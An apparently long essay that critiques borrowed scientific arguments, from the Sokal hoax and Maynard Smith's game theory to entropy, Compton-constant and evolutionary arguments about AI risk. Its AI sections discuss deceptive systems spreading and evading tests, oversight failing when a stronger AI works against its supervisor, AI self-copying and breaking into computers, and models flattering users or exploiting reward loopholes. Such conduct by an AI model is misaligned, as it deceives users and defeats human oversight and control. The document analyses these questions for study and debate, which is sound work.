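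The journal's editors did not ask a physicist to review the article. They said afterwards that they had found it odd but had taken it for a sincere attempt by a professional scientist to engage with their field. They therefore relied on Sokal's standing as a physicist when judging his views on culture. This one case does not show how common such lapses were.

Sokal and the physicist Jean Bricmont offered broader evidence in *Impostures intellectuelles* (1997), which collects passages where well-known French thinkers used mathematics and physics. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, for example, borrowed from topology, the study of properties that stay the same when a shape is stretched or bent. A topological account of the mind would at least have to define which mental states are points on a surface and which of those points are close together, but Sokal and Bricmont found no such definition.

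Critics objected that such passages were metaphors and should not be read as physics or mathematics. The philosopher Jacques Derrida complained in *Le Monde* that the two physicists had not studied the role of the scientific metaphors in the texts they attacked. Scientists use metaphors too, and a loose comparison can suggest a good hypothesis, as the mice with curled tails did for Schaumann. Sokal and Bricmont had anticipated the objection. They said that a metaphor usually explains something unfamiliar by comparing it to something familiar, but few readers of psychoanalysis know topology.

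That reply is too strict, since a metaphor may have purposes other than explanation. But a writer who defends a passage as metaphor gives up any support the mathematics might have lent to its conclusion. Lacan wanted to keep that support. When someone at a 1966 conference in Baltimore asked him whether his topology was just an analogy, he denied it and said that the torus, a surface shaped like a ring doughnut, was exactly the structure of the neurotic. The book criticised that claim in 1997.

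### Game theory in biology

The biologist John Maynard Smith also borrowed a mathematical theory from another field when he applied game theory to animals. Game theory analyses situations in which the best choice depends on what others choose. Its founders had in mind rational people, each trying to get the outcome they prefer, and animals do not obviously fit that description.

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, dealt with the difficulty by changing the theory. In place of utility, the numerical value a person puts on an outcome, he used the outcome's contribution to reproductive success. Natural selection took the place of reasoning. He also needed a new kind of solution, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which he had introduced with George Price in 1973. If E(A, B) is the payoff to an animal using strategy A against one using B, then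 strategy I is stable when, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I)

or the two are equal and E(I, J) > E(J, J). In a population where everyone uses I, a rare mutant using J then cannot spread.

An earlier attempt shows that the choice of definitions mattered. In 1961 the geneticist Richard Lewontin treated evolution as a game between a species and nature, in which the species tries to survive the worst that nature can do. Maynard Smith pointed out that this tacitly assumes selection for the good of the group, whereas his own version needed only selection among individuals.

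He applied it to contests in which two animals display at each other, without fighting, until one gives up. The winner gains v, and both animals lose an amount that rises with the length of the contest. If all animals gave up at the same moment, a mutant that held out slightly longer would win every time. If they all held out until each had lost more than half of v, their average losses would exceed their average gains, and a mutant that left immediately would do better. The only stable arrangement is for persistence to vary at random, following a particular distribution, with about 37 per cent of animals prepared to lose more than v.

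The model predicts that contests should vary greatly in length and that an animal's display should not reveal how long it will go on. Maynard Smith compared these predictions with a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, which agreed "rather well" with both. He admitted that the model did not explain why the fish used so many different displays.

The model also gave an average gain of zero from a contest, which seemed absurd because it suggested that animals competing for food would use up all the energy they won. Maynard Smith traced this to a misreading of v, which stands for the advantage of winning over losing. For a food item, that is the energy the loser must spend to find another. Losada and Heaphy had also reinterpreted a quantity when their model gave strange results, but the only justification for their new version was that it matched the data.

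Better tests followed. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith recalls that he learned after the 1973 paper appeared that the biologist Geoff Parker had already found dung flies behaving just as the theory predicted. The two then worked out that a visible difference between rivals, such as size or prior ownership, can settle a contest without a fight. For example, funnel-web spiders vibrate the web early in a dispute. This reveals their weights, and the lighter spider retreats. When experimenters glued a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser, that spider could win. Maynard Smith suspected that biologists cited the work so often partly because they hoped to prove it wrong.

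### Signs of a failed transfer

These cases suggest some signs that a field has misused a borrowed idea, but the cases are few and their outcomes are already known. Nobody has tested whether readers looking for these signs would have judged the cases correctly beforehand.

One sign of misuse is that a writer applies a borrowed theory unchanged to a subject that plainly differs from the original one. Fisher added a term for natural selection to the heat equation, and Maynard Smith replaced game theory's assumption that players are rational. Losada, however, kept Lorenz's equations unchanged, including constants that Saltzman had chosen for a fluid. Leaving a theory unchanged is acceptable if its conditions demonstrably hold, as they do when engineers apply catastrophe theory to structures under load.

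Another kind of misuse relies on a shared word instead of a reason. "Buoyant" can describe both a fluid and a cheerful meeting, and Sokal's parody used "choice" in the same way. A reader can test such a passage by replacing the word with a synonym. If Losada had called his best teams "cheerful" instead of "buoyant", nothing would have linked them to convection.

A theory is also suspect if nobody can measure its quantities independently, or if no observation would count against it. Biologists can count offspring and weigh spiders. A fish that signalled when it was about to give up would have been evidence against Maynard Smith's model. If a theory's only claim is that wars may start suddenly, it is compatible with a sudden war, a gradual one or no war.

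The positivity ratio had another warning sign that readers could notice without any mathematics. Fredrickson and Losada gave a threshold to five significant figures and applied it to everyone, based on hour-long meetings of eight-person business teams.

The number of citations is a poor guide to whether an idea is sound. By 1989, more than 330 publications had cited Maynard Smith and Parker's paper on contests between unequal rivals. The positivity ratio had about as many citations when Brown and his colleagues refuted it.

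## Arguments from physics: entropy, the will of the universe and the odds of catastrophe

Writers on both sides of the AI dispute borrow from thermodynamics, the science of heat and energy. Effective accelerationists cite it as a reason to develop AI as fast as possible. On the other side, a proposed "Second Law of Intelligence" predicts that AI systems will drift away from human goals. Both arguments use entropy, a word with two meanings.

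### Two kinds of entropy

In thermodynamics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from outside. If a gas has W equally likely arrangements of its molecules, its entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, a tiny number that converts the count into physical units. Suppose a partition confines 100 molecules to the left half of a box, and someone removes it. Each molecule now has twice as much room, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ and the gas spreads out. The chance of finding all 100 molecules back on the left at a given moment is about one in 10³⁰, and a real gas has vastly more molecules than that.

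The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system, which exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, does not fall. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, traces this law to a theorem of mechanics. According to the theorem, a set of possible states of an isolated system may change shape as the system evolves, but the set's volume stays the same. The states in which gas fills a box therefore cannot all evolve into the much smaller set of states in which every molecule is on the left.

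Entropy can still fall in one part of a system, as when a refrigerator lowers the entropy of its contents by heating the kitchen. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes living things the same way, as open systems that keep their own entropy low while raising it around them.

Information entropy is Shannon's measure of how unpredictable a message is. When calculated with natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325 nats.

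The formulas for the two entropies are the same apart from the constant k, but Norton argues that the resemblance is superficial. The formula measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, much as the variance does, and can appear in unrelated subjects. In a gas, the probabilities reflect how often the molecules pass through each state. A computer memory works only if its contents stay fixed, so the probabilities in that case reflect someone's ignorance of what it holds.

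Norton's wider view, that information has no fundamental role in thermodynamics, is controversial. Many physicists accept Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing one bit must create at least k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy. But that principle concerns the heat a computer gives off, which has no bearing on the goals of the program it runs.

### Dissipative adaptation

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its founders wrote that it aims to follow the "will of the universe" by "leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards futures with greater and smarter civilizations". For the physics, they cited Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when an outside source keeps supplying it with energy.

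England considers a system, such as a mixture of molecules, that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature while light or some other force drives it. He starts from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. For a change from one state to another,

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS / k)

where ΔS is the entropy that the change adds to the surroundings as heat. A billiard ball rolling at one metre per second has about 0.085 joules of energy, and friction turns this into heat as the ball stops. For the reverse to happen, the atoms of the cloth would have to push the ball back up to speed. At room temperature, the formula makes this less likely than the original motion by a factor of e raised to the power of about 20 billion billion.

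A change that gives off a lot of heat is therefore hard to undo. England's idea, called dissipative adaptation, is that a system driven by an outside energy source may move step by step into arrangements unusually good at absorbing energy from that particular source, because each step that absorbs energy and releases it as heat is hard to reverse. The result can look like adaptation even though nothing in the system reproduces.

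Heat is only one of several factors that determine which of two outcomes is more likely in England's mathematics. The answer also depends on how stable each outcome is, how easily the system could return from it, and how much the heat released varies from one path to another. Any of these can outweigh the average amount of heat, and they are very hard to calculate for anything complicated.

England himself warned in 2015 that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true". A system that has absorbed energy well may not keep doing so. A wine glass vibrates strongly when a singer hits the right note, but England wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". He concluded that "we cannot generally assume that dissipation rates must always increase over time".

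### From molecules to civilisations

The source result in the e/acc argument is a formula for the odds of different outcomes in a driven system. The target claim is that the universe favours ever smarter civilisations. The transfer claim is that societies meet the formula's conditions and that, under the formula, greater intelligence is the more likely outcome.

The first part is plausible on Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. But nobody can calculate the competing factors for a society, so we can't use the formula to predict that societies will become smarter. The second part has less support, because intelligence does not appear in the formula, and a forest fire releases the energy stored in trees far faster than the living forest does.

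E/acc supporters could reply that life may be the best available way to dissipate energy in some places, even if not in others. *The Entropy Principle and the Influence of Sociological Pressures on SETI* (2010) proposed the stronger hypothesis that the law of entropy could be a primary cause of intelligent species. Such a hypothesis might be true of a planet like Earth, but England's results do not establish it.

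This reasoning does not transfer to the universe as a whole, because the universe has no known surroundings with which to exchange heat and nothing outside it supplies energy. Life would also be a poor way to maximise entropy on that scale. A merger of two black holes, each three times as heavy as the Sun, would create more entropy than a civilisation using all the light of the Milky Way could in tens of billions of years.

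### From what happens to what ought to happen

Even if physics did favour smarter civilisations, that would not mean people should help bring them about. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Smallpox spread naturally for thousands of years, but that was no reason not to eradicate it. Anyone who argues from a physical tendency to a duty also needs a premise about what is good, which thermodynamics cannot provide.

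Some e/acc supporters do offer such a premise. They say they do not approve of everything nature does, but believe that life, broadly defined as anything that uses energy to preserve and copy itself, is worth expanding. People can reasonably debate that value. But it does not settle how fast to develop AI, because someone who holds it might want to slow down to protect the only intelligent life known to exist.

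The prediction is also in tension with the advice, because nobody would need a movement to promote smarter civilisations if thermodynamics guaranteed them. If human choices can prevent them, the tendency is weak enough for people to ask whether they want to follow it.

### The Second Law of Intelligence

In *The Second Law of Intelligence* (2025), Samih Fadli of Aeris Space Laboratory and Capitol Technology University uses entropy to argue that an AI system will inevitably drift from its intended goals unless people keep correcting it. He calls the comparison with thermodynamics "not merely metaphorical".

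Fadli defines a system's "ethical entropy" as

S = −Σ p(gᵢ) ln p(gᵢ)

where p(gᵢ) is the probability that the system pursues goal gᵢ. This is information entropy applied to goals. He proposes that it changes at the rate

dS/dt = σ − γ

where σ is the entropy that comes from random noise in training and from loopholes in the reward, and γ is "alignment work", the effort people put into correction.

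He expects a rise because he thinks that far more of the possible settings of a model's billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, produce bad goals than good ones. A training process with some randomness should therefore drift into the larger group of settings, as a gas fills a box. But the gas fills the box because it is isolated and its laws of motion preserve the volume of any set of states. Training meets neither condition, because data flows in from outside and training methods are designed to bring many different starting points to a small set of good solutions.

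If the number of settings decided the outcome, training could not produce a model that writes grammatical English, since almost all settings produce gibberish. Fadli could answer that training rewards grammar directly but good goals only imperfectly. That is a serious worry about AI, but it depends on what a particular training process rewards, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

The measure itself has another problem. The table gives the ethical entropy of a system with one intended goal and one harmful goal.

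| Time spent on intended goal | Time spent on harmful goal | Ethical entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

A system that always does harm has the same ethical entropy score as one that never does. Someone repairing the harmful system would have to increase its entropy before reducing it. Fadli partly acknowledges this in his definition, where he writes that zero represents perfect alignment "if that goal is the intended one". Later he drops the condition and describes a result of 0.00 nats as "near-perfect alignment".

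That result came from a simulation of his own equation, with values chosen to represent a language model with seven billion parameters. Ethical entropy started at 0.32 nats, the score for 90 per cent good behaviour. It rose to an average of 1.69 without alignment work and fell to zero with a large amount of it. Because the equation adds σ and subtracts γ, the simulation shows what the equation implies but doesn't test whether real AI systems follow it.

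### Measuring drift in real models

A follow-up paper, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025), examined answers from real models. A classifier sorted the answers into five kinds: good help, bad help, justified refusal, unjustified refusal and irrelevance. Models with more safety training had an average entropy of 0.12 nats, and those with less averaged 0.70.

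The difference shows that the first group behaved more consistently, but not necessarily better. A model that always gave bad help would score zero. One that answered a borderline question well half the time and justifiably refused the other half would score 0.69, almost the same as the less aligned group. The share of answers in each category would be more informative than the entropy.

The evidence for steady drift is weaker still. Fadli reports that entropy in the less aligned models rose by about 0.013 nats per step over 1,000 simulated steps, but he explains in his methods section that he assumed a constant rate. At that rate entropy would rise by 13 nats in total, but with five categories it cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

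Researchers can study drift without a law of this kind. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) analyses how further training can damage a model's safety, and measures the loss of alignment by how far the model's behaviour diverges from that of a reference model assumed to be aligned. A standard measure of divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of a behaviour in the model under test and qᵢ its probability in the reference. If the reference model behaves well 99 per cent of the time, a model that always behaves badly has a divergence of 4.6 nats, and one that always behaves well has 0.01. This measure distinguishes the two cases that ethical entropy confuses, although it is only as good as the choice of reference.

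In *Intelligence Entropy Principle and the ADE Stability Engineering Framework*, Dexing Liu (2026) makes a more modest claim about groups of AI agents working together. He proposes that their disorder grows exponentially, but calls this an "Engineering Principle" and not a physical law. He says that outside controls can suppress the growth and that "disorder" is a combined score for several kinds of failure. Evidence for the principle, stated this way, has to come from AI agents and not from thermodynamics.

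Liu is somewhat inconsistent, since his glossary still calls the principle a "thermodynamic tendency". His evidence includes about 100,000 trials of messages between agents. Without a checking procedure, 69 to 98 per cent of messages silently failed to get through, while almost none failed with one. The trials are good evidence that the checking procedure works, but they do not show that disorder grows exponentially with time.

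Entropy also appeals to people who doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, is possible. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) asks whether some principle could rule out the more extravagant claims about superintelligence, as the second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. The paper presents this as a line of research, which is reasonable. Physics does limit what computers can do, but anyone who offers such a limit as reassurance would have to show that it lies close to human ability.

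AI systems may still need maintenance to keep their goals. Fadli cites research in which models learned to flatter users or exploit loopholes in their rewards, and those findings do not depend on his law. Shannon's warning about people who borrowed his terms without doing the experiments applies to the law but not to those findings.

### The number behind the Compton constant

Another argument borrows from the history of nuclear physics. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans will lose control of a superintelligent AI. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who oversaw part of the American atomic bomb project and is supposed to have calculated the odds that the first bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Max Tegmark, a co-author of the paper, is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology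 and a prominent campaigner for AI safety.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse. J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel from California to discuss it with Compton. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation.

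Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, found ignition extremely unlikely. Bethe (1946) explained that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about one million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in the Sun, carbon would take millions of years to react. In a secret report the same year, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy gained and lost at different temperatures and found that the losses were always greater.

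These calculations produced a margin of safety, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, rather than a probability. The probability seems to come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less".

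Later writers changed the number. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give one in three million. Engels and colleagues give 3×10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000.

| Source | Figure | Chances per ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Buck, 1959 | Slightly less than three in a million | 30 |
| Horgan; The Guardian | Slightly less than one in three million | 3.3 |
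| Engels and colleagues | Less than 3×10⁻⁵ | 300 |

The largest figure is 90 times the smallest. Engels and colleagues call the story "apocryphal" but then write that the estimate led Compton to support the test.

Bethe denied there had ever been such a probability. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, he added that Compton had not seen the calculations. Batzel, the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, also rejected Dudley's fears in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975), calling ignition "completely impossible".

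Bethe had used softer language soon after the war, when Time quoted him telling senators that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". There were some grounds for caution, because in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. The 1946 report relied on an estimate based on the size of the nuclei. Physicists at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s and found fusion even less likely than estimated.

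Bethe was saying that the physics ruled out ignition. A careful person in 1945 could still have allowed a small chance that the theory or the calculation was wrong. Estimating that chance would have meant judging how reliable the physicists' work was, because it could not be derived from the energy calculation itself.

### Tegmark's 90 per cent

According to The Guardian, Tegmark said he had done calculations like Compton's and found a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. The article does not explain how he reached the figure. Engels and colleagues write that experts disagree widely about the Compton constant. They write that their own method could provide an estimate after it is tested in more realistic settings.

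Their main results concern weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. When the two differed by 400 points on a scale of general ability, the estimated chance of successful supervision ranged from 9.4 to 51.7 per cent across four simplified tests, so the chance of failure ranged from 48.3 to 90.6 per cent. Tegmark's 90 per cent may come from the top of this range, although that is a guess.

If so, it also assumes that the tests resemble the control of a real superintelligence and that the gap in ability is about 400 points. A larger gap would make failure more likely. The researchers also instructed the stronger system to work against its supervisor, so their results estimate the chance that supervision fails if an AI tries to defeat it. If there were a 20 per cent chance that it would try, a failure rate of 90 per cent would mean an 18 per cent chance of losing control in this way. Losing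 control may or may not then lead to an existential catastrophe.

The comparison with the bomb is weakest here. Bethe wrote that physicists could do the ignition calculation "without making any assumptions going beyond the range of well explored phenomena". The energies were lower than those normally used in laboratories, and the stars provided a partial check. There is no comparably reliable theory of how an AI more capable than any yet built will behave, so a company that follows Tegmark's advice cannot do the same kind of calculation.

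There is still a good case for demanding numbers, because regulators can enforce a numerical limit. Engels and colleagues note that American regulators set such limits for other dangerous technologies, such as less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Tegmark told The Guardian that it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hopes that several companies agreeing on an estimate would create the political will for international safety rules.

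A numerical estimate also lets readers calculate how a risk accumulates, which they cannot do if they are told only that it is "low". If the chance of permanently losing control is 1 per cent each year, the chance of still having control falls to one half after 69 years. At 10 per cent a year, this takes less than seven years.

People may trust a number because it looks scientific, and repeat it without knowing where it came from. Writers have cited Compton's supposed odds for decades, in at least three versions, although nobody has produced the calculation behind them. A company that publishes an estimate should therefore publish its method, its assumptions and the range of results that other reasonable assumptions would give. It should also repeat the work for each more capable system. Bethe thought in 1946 that even much improved bombs would probably not ignite the atmosphere, but he still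 considered a new, detailed assessment "absolutely essential" before each test of an improved design.

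## Arguments from evolution: selfish machines and humans who escaped their genes

Two arguments about AI risk borrow from evolutionary biology, and people often confuse them. The first is that natural selection will act on AI systems and favour those that put their own spread ahead of human interests. The second uses human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but their descendants use contraception and want many things besides children. An AI system may likewise end up with goals other than the ones its developers trained it for.

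The first argument requires a population of AI systems that compete and multiply over many generations, whereas the second could apply to a single system trained once. They also rest on opposite lessons from evolution, the first that it is good at producing creatures that spread their genes, and the second that it failed to produce a creature that wants to spread them. Both lessons can be true, because behaviour can spread genes without anyone intending it, but evidence for one argument is not evidence for the other.

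### Lewontin's conditions

The best-known version of the first argument is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He bases the first premise on three conditions that Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs wherever all three hold, in living things or anything else.

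| Condition | In animals | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: individuals differ | Mutation and sexual reproduction create differences | Companies build different systems, and customers adapt them to different jobs |
| Differential fitness: some kinds leave more copies than others | Some animals survive longer or have more young | People copy the systems that are cheaper, more accurate or more appealing |
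| Heredity: offspring resemble their parents | Young inherit genes | New versions reuse the code, data and designs of earlier ones |

AI development meets all three conditions, though loosely in places. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI companies borrow ideas from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents. The more often companies do either, the harder it is for selection to build up a trait gradually along one line of descent.

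Meeting Lewontin's conditions proves little, because so many things meet them. Hendrycks's own examples include languages, musical genres and car designs. He notes that car designs, unlike AI agents, cannot act for themselves. That distinction is fair, but it means the conditions alone cannot show that AI is dangerous. When they are met, some traits will spread, but the conditions don't determine which ones.

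Hendrycks also uses "selfish" more broadly than most people do, for behaviour that helps an AI system's information to spread, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. By this definition, a system that automates a task and puts someone out of work is often behaving selfishly. A reader could accept that such systems will spread without accepting that they will try to take control from people.

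### How a deceptive system spreads or dies out

Suppose that 1 per cent of the AI systems in use deceive their users, and that in every round of copying people copy the deceptive kind 10 per cent more often than the honest kind. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so after n rounds it is

1.1ⁿ / 99

The ratio of deceptive to non-deceptive systems reaches 1 after about 48 rounds, when half the systems are deceptive. If people copy the deceptive kind 10 per cent less often than the other kind, each round multiplies the ratio by 0.9, so it shrinks.

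| Round | Deceptive share if copied 10% more often | Deceptive share if copied 10% less often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 24 | 9% | 0.08% |
| 48 | 50% | 0.006% |
| 96 | 99% | 0.00004% |

In a population of 10,000, a share of 0.006 per cent is less than one system, so deceptive systems have probably died out by round 48.

Lewontin's conditions hold in both columns, but the outcome depends on who decides what gets copied and whether they can recognise deception. Customers who cannot tell flattery from good advice might prefer the deceptive systems, while a developer who tests for deception would discard the ones it caught. If deceptive systems have a 10 per cent advantage, a test that removes only one in eleven of them each round is enough to cancel it, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1.

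### The comparison with domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise is true in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes a farmer choosing which animals breed. His second premise is true mainly of blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Blind selection has made selfishness common in the wild, but breeders have produced many meek and obedient kinds of dog, partly by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding.

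Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) also predicts that people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and so which lineages grow. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, goes further and rejects biological metaphors for engineered systems, because people are responsible for what they build in a way they are not for evolution.

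Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Some breeders select dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. They deny only that competition between companies is enough to make AI selfish.

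A clever AI system might work out which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a motive to pretend would already be selfish, so pretending cannot explain how selection made it selfish in the first place. They are right about the evolutionary argument, but training could produce the motive without any selection between systems, which is the subject of the second argument.

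### Competition as the breeder

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding. His best reply is that people who seem to be choosing often have little choice. A company that holds back a profitable but untrustworthy system may lose its customers to a less careful rival, and untrustworthy systems will spread anyway. People may also come to depend on a system too heavily to withdraw it.

As historical support, he cites Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using explicit rules that people could inspect. Modern systems learn from data and perform far better, but even their developers do not fully understand them. This shows that competition can erode a useful safety property, but being hard to understand does not make a system selfish.

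Boudry and Friederich offer counterexamples to the idea that competition erodes safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and governments regulated it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed Pan Am's poor security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to lower its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand.

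The airline comparison works best for failures that people can see. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers. But if an AI adviser tells clients what they want to hear, they may like it and recommend it to others. The argument from competition is therefore strongest for traits that help a product sell and are hard to detect.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how such a trait can spread. The researchers set up populations of twenty AI agents, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, they did a sum with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were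 altered copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. The agents never learned the payment rule or whether their answers were right. Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the first and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the second. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, so the fall was not a side effect of how they altered the prompts.

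Working through a sum takes tokens, so prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" saved money but made the agents less accurate, even though nobody had selected for wrong answers. Plant breeders were similarly surprised when some new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

Both sides can find support in these results. The payment rule decided which agents multiplied, as Boudry and Friederich would expect, but it also changed a trait that nobody had priced. The second market was unusual because it paid in full for wrong sums. Real customers would soon stop paying for bad arithmetic, but they might not notice the same decline in legal or medical advice, which is much harder to check.

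### What evolutionary biologists have said

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. Szathmáry wrote a standard work on evolution with John Maynard Smith, who brought game theory into biology. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they do not. This is almost the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but the three are much less confident that people will stay in control.

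According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, farm animals stayed controllable because farmers chose traits that do not help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. The team also warn that an AI system could do harm without being very intelligent, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

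Another reason is that imperfect control favours whatever can evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a test removes 20 per cent of deceptive systems each round. Their number relative to honest systems is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, each round, so it falls. But if one deceptive system in a thousand can evade the test and pass on that ability, its line still grows by a factor of 1.1 each round and would make up half the population after about 121 rounds. Unless the developers improved the test in the meantime, it would delay the spread of deception by 73 rounds but not prevent it.

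Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that they would improve it. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without a catastrophe. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves in a game. His better point is that having many breeders is different from having none. Thousands of people breeding dogs for different purposes produced many kinds of dog, and the users and companies who now adapt AI systems also want different things.

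The two sides continued the exchange in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say the ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that society should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. This principle is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty and does not make the worst outcome more likely.

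The reply also contains a clear case of borrowed authority. Müller and colleagues write that their "converging 'intuition'" with Hendrycks about the need for immediate regulation should alarm readers. The agreement is not fully independent, since they cite Hendrycks's paper to support one of their own arguments. Their expertise makes them credible on how organisms escape attempts at control, but whether AI systems will soon copy themselves beyond human control is mainly a question about software and computer security. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accordingly ask for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to determine when a particular AI system has become able to evolve.

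The biologists Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, and Michael Hochberg suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that people and AI might become so interdependent that selection acts on the two together. They call the idea speculative. If that happened, it would make less sense to ask whether selection favours AI over humans, because the two would no longer be competitors.

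### Humans who escaped their genes

These biologists were writing about the first argument, which concerns selection among AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares make the second argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares presented at Harvard.

Their argument starts from inclusive fitness, biologists' measure of how well an individual spreads its genes. It counts the individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring that relatives have because of its help, with less weight for more distant relatives. A niece counts half as much as a daughter because she shares half as many of the individual's genes. Over millions of years, natural selection favoured traits that raised this number, and in humans it produced general intelligence.

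Yet hardly anyone tries to maximise their inclusive fitness. A man who did would donate to as many sperm banks as would take him. People want things that used to go together with fitness, such as sex, company and sweet food. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to the energy in ripe fruit, but it now also leads people to sweeteners with almost no energy. The mismatch between what people wanted and what spread their genes became obvious only when technology gave them new options.

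Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in small steps that improve its score, rather than by writing its goals into it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to acquire wants that were associated with high scores during training, and to pursue them in unwelcome ways once it is capable enough to have new options. To apply the evolution argument to AI, they claim that training shares the feature of evolution that caused the mismatch in humans.

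### Pope's objection

Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for when an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour does not keep up. People who expect this often cite human history, in which abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very fast. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) denies that this history supports their prediction.

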